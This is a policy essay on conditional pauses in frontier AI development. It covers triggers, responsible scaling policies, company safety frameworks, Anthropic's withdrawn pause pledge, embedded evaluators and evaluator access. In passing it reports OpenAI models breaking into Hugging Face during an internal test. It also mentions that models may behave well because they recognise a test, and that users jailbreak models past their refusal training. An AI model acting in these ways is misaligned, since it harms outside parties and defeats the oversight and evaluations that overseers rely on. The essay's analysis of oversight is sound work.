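# Conditional pauses in frontier AI development: who decides, who checks, and how companies are held to the decision

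## What a conditional pause is and what it has to settle

A conditional pause is a promise or a rule to stop specified work on AI when a stated condition holds, and to resume it when a second condition does. The trigger is the finding or event that starts the pause, and the resumption condition is what someone must show before the work may restart. Conditional pauses apply mainly to frontier developers, the handful of companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others) that train the most capable general AI models. Nobody can fully predict what such a model will be able to do from the plans for it, so developers find out afterwards, partly through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help to build a biological weapon. A conditional pause can require a developer to stop work if a test finds such a capability.

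One test result can stop different kinds of work, depending on which safeguard is missing. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the example of a language model that can walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer then needs two safeguards. Users, including the company's own staff, must be unable to get that help from the model. Thieves must also be unable to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because whoever holds the weights can get around the restrictions. If the first safeguard is missing, the developer has to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If the second is missing, it has to secure the weights as well as it can and develop no further models with that ability until its security is good enough.

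### Pauses without a condition, and pacing

The best-known call for a pause contained no such test. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute's answers to common questions excluded other AI research and systems already on the market from the pause. More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by its first anniversary, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), but the companies kept training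 larger models.

That proposal could be called conditional only in that it drew a line at GPT-4. The line was based on a level of power, not on demonstrated danger, and no evidence from a developer would have shortened the six months. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for joint pauses by developers, likewise says that the early calls for a moratorium were not linked to dangerous-capability evaluations.

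Unconditional proposals have since grown more ambitious. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would make chips that can only run existing ones, so people would keep using the models they have. Members of the group wrote in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the pause's length would depend partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. But a political decision would start the pause, regardless of any model's test results.

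"Pacing", the word that company leaders preferred in 2026, means slowing the work without halting it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the aim as slowing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the tools to brake if necessary but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, did not ask for a pause.

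The border between pacing and pausing is less clean than this makes it sound. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week later by a group that forecasts AI development, offers four options for a government:

- Companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, which leaves none for training.
- They spend at least, say, 70 percent on customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results they publish.
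- They use only models that finished training some months ago, perhaps nine, to help with AI research.
- They stay below a ceiling on risk (the example is a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month), with outside assessors estimating the figure.

The first of these is simply a pause. The last works much like a conditional pause, because a company over the ceiling must stop what it is doing or make it safer. Whether someone accepts or rejects the word "pause" is a poor guide to what they would stop, as Amodei's position shows. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026, but in the same essay he proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His proposal is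 effectively a conditional pause.

### The stages at which work can stop

A frontier model passes through four stages, and a pause can apply to any of them. The first is pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. This is the longest and most expensive stage, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explained when Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Much of a model's skill at long practical jobs such as programming comes from this stage. The third is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model, before or without any public release. The fourth is public release. This order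 is only rough, since staff can use early versions while training continues.

Stopping before pretraining is the most thorough choice, because the model is never created, but it is also the choice with the least evidence to support it. Nobody can test a model that does not exist, so the decision has to rest on the previous model or on the state of the company's safeguards. Anthropic's delay was of this kind. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted it, and that he would extend it if safety progress by January did not satisfy him. The delay therefore had a loose resumption condition and no trigger.

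When a company stops at release, there is a finished model to examine, and outsiders can see whether the stop happened. There were several such stops in 2026. Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it, as Fortune (2026) reported. But a model that the public cannot use may still be running inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. One of them was a pre-release model, according to The Decoder, so a rule that governed only release would not have applied to it.

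Internal deployment also matters because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. A pause can restrict this use alone. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay from December 2026, objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies.

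A halt to training also doesn't freeze what a model can do. For this reason, METR counted better tools, better prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data) as forms of "scaling". The AI Futures Project noted that companies could stockpile training data for use after a pause, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. If a rule only requires companies to stop training, people will have to argue later about whether it covers these activities, probably under time pressure.

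### The argument for waiting for evidence

*Aim for conditional pauses*, an essay from a September 2023 written debate among people concerned with AI risk, argues for a conditional pause rather than an immediate one, even if the danger is serious. It describes a law under which regulators would require a developer to stop improving its system once standardised tests put the system above a threshold of riskiness, with some margin for error. The developer could continue only after producing enough evidence that the harm would not occur.

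Part of the argument for a later pause is that safety researchers would have more powerful models to study, which the author expected to help many lines of work a great deal. More tentatively, the author thought a later pause would also last longer, because evidence of danger should become clearer as models improve, and the will to stop should grow with it. Before the pause, people would also get practice handling misuse that they could otherwise only speculate about.

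The other reasons for making a pause conditional are political. Most people can agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, which narrows the dispute to which systems those are. A rule about future models also takes nothing away from anyone today. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued similarly in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies and governments give up possible future value much more readily than value they already have, and offered this as a reason to seek commitments early. There is some evidence of broad support. In a survey of 51 experts that *Coordinated Pausing* cites, 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". But people who agree with that statement may still disagree on every actual case, because they may differ on what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous.

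The essay's author conceded that a flat pause has some advantages. It is easier to explain, which matters a lot in public campaigning, and it has fewer parts for a company to game. It is also more likely to start before systems become dangerous. To address that last point, the author proposed a low trigger for the conditional pause. Development would pause once an agent, meaning a model that acts on its own over many steps, passed ten or more of the tasks that METR (then called ARC Evals) had devised to test whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. In the discussion that followed, the author called this trigger too weak, meaning that the test was too easy to pass, and wanted a harder one, which would make the pause come later. The author still preferred the easy version to a ban on very large models.

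One critic in that discussion doubted that anyone could write a clear criterion for too much risk, and wanted a ban above a fixed size until a regulator existed. The author answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" is also a criterion. This seems right as far as it goes, since any pause short of a total ban needs a line somewhere. The critic's better point was that international agreements take years, so a pause that waits for a warning needs its arrangements in place before the warning arrives. The author accepted this and wanted work on the conditional rule to begin immediately. The author also took seriously two remaining worries, that progress might come in a burst once a pause ended and that less careful developers might use the pause to catch up. A conditional pause also assumes that tests give warning early enough, a factual question that the debate could not settle.

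### Responsible scaling policies

Companies took up the conditional pause in the form of the responsible scaling policy. METR defined this in 2023 as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until the protections improve. Hubinger called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that the company may build a more capable model only if its test results allow it.

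According to METR, a good policy should state the limits (which test results would make it unsafe to continue), the protections each level of danger requires, how evaluations will catch early signs of danger, what the company will do if it cannot improve its protections quickly, and how others can check and criticise the company to hold it accountable. Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A developer's published policy linking levels of capability or risk to required safeguards is now usually called a safety framework. Each promise in it is an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and if they are not, the company delays.

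Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause should want a good policy of this sort. Someone who asks for a pause presumably has in mind something that would end it, so they should write that down as the resumption condition. Someone with nothing in mind wants a stop, which he thought unrealistic at the time. It is useful to ask of any proposal what would end the pause. As one reader pointed out in reply, the policies of 2023 were vague about which tests the company would run, what would follow from a bad result and which safeguards would then be enough. Hubinger said that nobody yet knew what could demonstrate the safety of a model capable of taking over, and he wanted the policies to openly leave that condition unspecified.

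METR also allowed that a developer might in some circumstances continue past its own limit if it thought its rivals' continued work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its work was no longer safe. A decision to proceed despite a trigger or an objection is an override. The obvious worry about this one is that every company will consider its rivals the dangerous ones. METR did not regard these policies as a substitute for regulation.

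### Eight questions

Any proposal for a conditional pause, whether a company's promise or a statute, has to answer the following.

1. Which developers, models and kinds of work does the rule cover?
2. What finding or event triggers the pause?
3. Who decides that the trigger has occurred, and who can override it?
4. What can the decider see of the company's models, records and staff?
5. Which work stops, and which may continue?
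6. What must someone show, and to whom, before the work restarts?
7. What happens to a company that breaks the rule?
8. Who may change the rule, and how?

METR's five components cover much of this list, but they include no penalty and leave the decision with the developer. Most of the disagreement since then has been about that decision. Some people would keep it inside the company. Others would still let the company decide but would add embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer on a continuing basis with employee-like access (access to staff, systems and records comparable to an employee's). A stronger version gives an outsider stop authority, the power to halt an activity, as distinct from the power to inspect it, advise on it or publish findings about it. An independent body with both stop authority and access to the developer is an outside supervisor. Still others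 would rely on competitors acting together, or on the state.

Who decides on a pause affects how most of the other questions are answered. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed pretraining, and that the company alone will judge when its safety work is good enough. A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, but it also loses money every week they stand idle. A government can force a developer to stop, but it depends on someone giving it access to the work in question.

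## The view that the company should decide for itself

People who would leave the decision with the developer point first to its knowledge. Its staff watch a model's abilities develop during training, and they know which safeguards work and which are still only planned. An outsider has to ask for this information and may not know what to ask for. The developer can also act fastest. Its chief executive can halt a training run within hours of bad news, whereas a regulator would first have to learn of the problem, understand it, and probably give the company a chance to respond.

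The rules also need frequent correction, as Anthropic's log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy shows. The company at first ran its full set of tests every three months, but moved to six after finding that the schedule put frequent testing ahead of careful testing. It stopped asking its board to approve particular tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. In 2026 it twice revised its definition of the point at which AI can automate AI research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". A law that fixed such details in 2023 would have been out of date within about a year.

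When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, and that in one domain it had not designed its tests to leave the required safety margin. Outsiders would probably never have found this out, so the disclosure counts in the company's favour. But Anthropic also judged for itself that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it dealt with the late tests and the missing margin by relaxing the requirements. Both changes may have been right, but nobody else was in a position to check.

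### From a capability to a delay

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. He considered the danger that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, allowing far more people to make such weapons. He thought the best models of the time probably could not do this.

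The first step is to choose a "tripwire", the capability that triggers the commitment. In the example, a model crosses the tripwire if its interactive advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The safeguards are much like the two in METR's version of the case. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Karnofsky explained that withholding the advice is hard because users can often "jailbreak" a model by finding a pattern of dialogue that gets round its training to refuse dangerous requests.

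The last step is the delay. A developer that cannot put the safeguards in place should not deploy the model or even store it. The ban on storage makes the commitment stricter than it first looks, because a company that may not keep a model past the tripwire can't safely train right up to it. The company probably has to pause at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the tripwire.

Karnofsky hoped that voluntary commitments would give regulators a tested design to copy, so he did not necessarily see the company as the final judge. But someone has to decide what counts as a "substantial chance" or a "determined" attacker. When a company writes and applies its own commitment, it makes those decisions itself, usually when pausing has become expensive.

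### Three companies' rules

OpenAI's first safety framework, as Karnofsky described it, followed this pattern closely. It graded models from "low" to "critical" in each area of risk. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was "high" or below.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the later texts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in 2025. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

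| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | In-house experts draft a risk report; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination | An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends; company leaders decide | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Who may override it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case leans heavily on risks from rivals; otherwise the text names nobody | Leaders may decide without the advisory group; the board may reverse their decision | The text names nobody |
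| What the board sees | The report, the decision and internal comments, after approval | Whatever reports its safety committee requires | Unspecified |
| What must stop | Development and deployment, but only in two situations that depend on competitors | Further development, at the "critical" level | No clear, binding halt to either |

OpenAI's text gave its board the stronger power to reverse a decision, since directors could overrule management on any of these questions. But they had to learn of the decision in time, and they were still directors of the company that would lose the money. Anthropic's board normally hears of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. Google DeepMind's previous version named three internal councils. The 2025 text replaced them with the unnamed "function", so an outsider could not tell who would order a halt.

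OpenAI's requirement to halt also did not cover withdrawing a model that people were already using. If a company discovers a dangerous capability after release, stopping development of the next model does not reduce the danger from the one already in use.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, graded the twelve companies that had published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One or two researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores. A firm promise ("we will") earned more than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

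The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34 percent overall, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 and the median company 18. A hypothetical company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54. Governance is the area that matters most for deciding on a pause, and the results there were as follows.

| | Governance score |
|---|---|
| Best practice from all twelve combined | 75% |
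| Anthropic | 49% |
| G42 | 38% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Median | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |

The gap between the top row and the median was wider in governance than in any other area. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is a problem of adoption, since AI companies could copy the risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had.

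These figures measure documents, so a company that wrote a good policy and ignored it would score higher than a careful company with a terse policy. The grading also rewards a company for having a threshold, whether or not the threshold is in the right place. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance. It also published its reasons for every score. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy, which was rewritten in 2026.

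Meta's framework was one of the few that required development to pause. Stelling and colleagues found a clear commitment to stop if the company's safeguards failed, and gave it 50 percent on that criterion, a top score it shared with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But the commitment applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the listed threats. Suppose that two companies each build a model that can guide Karnofsky's novice. The second model enables nothing unique, so on a plain reading Meta would have to stop only if it built its model first, even though either model would presumably be equally useful to a terrorist.

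### Checks inside the company

If a company judges itself, a lot depends on whether anyone inside can stop the people in charge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on development and deployment, interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches. Graders gave Anthropic 75 percent for having such an officer and the median company zero, but they could not tell whether the officer was meant to make the decisions or challenge them. The current policy has the officer and the chief executive decide jointly but has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

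A board safety committee is further from daily management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand information from the company's leaders, and the graders gave OpenAI 90 percent for this. They gave Anthropic 25 percent because its board received reports but had no committee devoted to risk.

Anthropic has a different body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created with trustees who had no financial stake in the company and the power to choose some of its directors. Changes to the policy in April 2026 let the trust request an outside review of a risk report and gave it approval over who carries out such reviews. The trust still cannot block a decision in ordinary cases. Its approval, along with the board's, is required only when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role. This is an argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger its competitors already pose. Requiring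 a second approval here is sensible, because this is the argument a company under pressure would most like to believe. But management writes the report, so it is also the first to judge whether that argument played a major role.

Employees may be a better check than any of these, because they know what is going on. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect people who report, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic scored 90 percent for this and OpenAI 25 percent, largely because OpenAI's framework lacked a promise against retaliation. But dissenters need to see the evidence, and Anthropic has recently narrowed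 access to it. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the complete risk reports. Now at least 200 employees must get them, which is still a large number of potential whistleblowers, and the rest see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some material and its own growth as reasons for the change.

### What directors may do when a pause costs money

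Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Later that month, Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to its models.

Directors can almost certainly accept such costs lawfully. Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, rarely second-guess directors who act in good faith, inform themselves properly and have no personal stake in the outcome. Even the board of an ordinary company could defend a pause by arguing that a catastrophe would also destroy the shareholders' investment. Anthropic's board has more room because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the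 public benefit named in its charter. A board that weighed these honestly could accept a real loss, as long as a person of sound judgment might make the same decision.

The same law leaves the board equally free not to pause. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance it requires, not people whom a model endangers. The listing made such suits easier in one respect, because holders of $2 million worth of shares in a listed company may sue, whereas in a private company they need 2 percent of the stock, which at Anthropic's size means billions of dollars. It is unclear whether those shareholders would sue for more caution or less. Most of the pressure will probably come from outside the courts. Shareholders can sell, and a falling share price hurts employees who hold stock, some of whom would otherwise be likely to support a pause. Public benefit status therefore removes an excuse for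 refusing to pause without giving the company a reason to pause.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

The main objection to letting a company set its own commitments is that it can later drop them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". In its note on the 2024 revision, Anthropic reaffirmed a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

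Version 3.0 split this into two parts. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, including the demanding standard of a strong argument that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic now writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

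A promise to delay survives in an appendix, for "highly capable" models only. Under the current definition these are models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that bring about something like a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The promise applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or, in the policy's words, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
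- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In the first situation, the company has to pause only while its lead is significant. A company that is six months ahead would have to pause for six months at most, and probably less, since the lead stops being significant before it disappears. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the race that people who want pauses worry about most. The promises also wouldn't cover Karnofsky's example unless the model could automate research as well. For a model that can help a novice obtain a weapon, Anthropic says that it will keep protections at least as strong as its present ones and expects to meet the industry standard, but it no longer commits to a delay if it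 fails.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger depends on what all developers do, so if one stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could not specify in advance which tests and safeguards future models would need, and that its earlier lists of required controls had proved too rigid. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

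The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments it found reasonable. He gave it credit for doing so openly, since quietly breaking its word later would have been worse. Others disagreed about whether the old promise had been firm. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that the text had plainly been unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others accepted equivalent policies, it could have said so. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

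The commenter is mostly right, but the 2025 version already had an exception for careless rivals. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would be small. The rewrite made this exception the normal case. Anthropic previously needed evidence about its rivals to be excused from delaying, and now it is not obliged to delay unless it has such evidence. This seems to weaken the promise measurably, because good evidence about rivals is scarce. Anthropic itself admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

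In exchange, Anthropic mainly offers public disclosure. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. It also sets itself public goals and grades its progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal from February 2026 was to find ways past its own biological and chemical weapons filters as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company gave itself until January 2027 and declared the goal met in October 2026. The goal had a deadline and a defined test, which makes it better than most corporate promises. But these goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one.

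Readers of version 3.0 also asked whether Anthropic could still pause outside the two situations, and in April the company clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit. In November it delayed its next model by six weeks, though no clause required it to. A defender of self-binding can fairly cite this as evidence that the people running a company matter more than its written policy. But outsiders can't rely on a company to pause when it is free not to, and they can rely only a little more on a written rule. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. California can now fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but the developer still decides what the framework says.

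Like Anthropic, other developers take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it judge its safeguards against competitors' practice, and Google DeepMind's added a similar provision that year. If every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs, and they can do so without breaking any rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds, by contrast, can penalise a careful company while a careless one goes ahead. Both problems seem real, and a company acting alone cannot avoid them.

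Anthropic's own policy acknowledges that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, likewise wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

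## The view that outsiders should check and the company decide

When a developer promises to pause, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it kept the promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed a remedy that leaves the decision to pause with the company. Every frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models reliably do what their developers intend). It would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.

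He described embedded evaluators as the key to making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic's later delay of pretraining shows why they are needed. Outsiders had only the company's word that training would otherwise have begun in November, which someone who had read the original schedule could have confirmed. An evaluator with access to usage logs could also check whether Anthropic keeps a new model out of capability research for 14 days, and whether the work it exempts is really safety work.

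Evaluators might also ease the collective action problem that led Anthropic to withdraw its old pledge. The company's remaining promises to delay depend on evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack. If evaluators worked inside every frontier developer and could publish what they found, each company would know much more about the others. Fear of leaks makes this harder. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent evaluators from comparing two companies from the inside.

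This kind of check can hold a company only to what it has promised. Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to delay in only two narrow situations, so an evaluator could truthfully report full compliance even if the company never paused. The better defence of Amodei's plan is that evaluators also judge the risk itself. If they are free to report publicly, they can say that a model is dangerous even when its developer has broken no promise.

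Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to catch risks before they reach the public. But a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot send them away, and the agency that employs them can order it to change its conduct. Embedded evaluators have no comparable stop authority, though they have more freedom to publish their findings, which bank examiners must generally keep confidential. Amodei's plan therefore relies mostly on publicity to achieve what bank regulators achieve through legal power. Legal power isn't always enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed.

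### OpenAI's pledge and the White House accord

On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said it wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, but developers could protect sensitive information.

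On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced its main clauses. Each company agreed to:

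1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended";
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from both the internal teams and the outsiders, and to make sure that problems get fixed.

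The third clause is narrower than Amodei's proposal. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a weak control that works as designed would pass the audit. The auditor's reports go to the board, and none of the four clauses provides for publishing them. The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but for now a company that ignores its steps faces no legal penalty. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

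### Degrees of access

Evaluators and companies disagree mostly about what evaluators may see. The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | Why a developer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the released model, and how well its refusals hold up | Few reasons, apart from the cost of heavy use and the difficulty of telling testers from attackers |
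| Model without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing holds it back, and so what a thief or a successful jailbreaker would gain | Security, since this is the most dangerous version to let out |
| Training checkpoints and logs | When an ability or a bad habit appeared, and whether the training rewarded it | Trade secrets about training methods and computing power |
| Internal records and incident transcripts | Whether the company followed its own rules, and what actually happened in an accident | Customers' privacy, legal privilege and the risk of embarrassment |
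| Staff interviews | Doubts that nobody wrote down, and which records are worth asking for | Leaks, and the time of expensive staff |
| Continuing presence | How the company makes decisions, and whether its habits change when no inspection is due | Cost, and the knowledge that evaluators take with them when they leave |

If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, an evaluator who has only the public interface learns something about its safeguards but almost nothing about whether it could have helped. Removing the safeguards lets the evaluator test that ability separately and estimate how much damage someone could do with stolen weights.

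Even an unrestricted model may behave well because it has recognised a test, so evaluators also want to read its chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers or acts. In the pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, so that it could assess the risk from agents the companies used themselves. Outsiders cannot test such models through a public product. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from more access because its business is evaluating models, but the warning seems reasonable, since a developer could be running its most capable model for months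 before the public sees it.

Outsiders can also check a company's argument by reading its internal documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. METR says it read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, read a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider with this material can find gaps in the company's argument, but has to rely on the company for most of the underlying facts.

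The inquiry into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows the danger of letting the company select the records. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. The omission may have been innocent, and the investigators praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they noticed the omission only because they already had enough material to see that something was missing. Evaluators with a continuing presence at the company and the right to search its records themselves would depend much less on luck.

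### What the companies have arranged

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The deal allows Accenture to evaluate other developers and Anthropic to use other evaluators. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* noted that Anthropic meanwhile continued to train and release frontier models.

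A month later the company went further with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, who have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic now sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described:

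- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August one.
- The second tier gets more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.
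- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish. In October METR was its only member.

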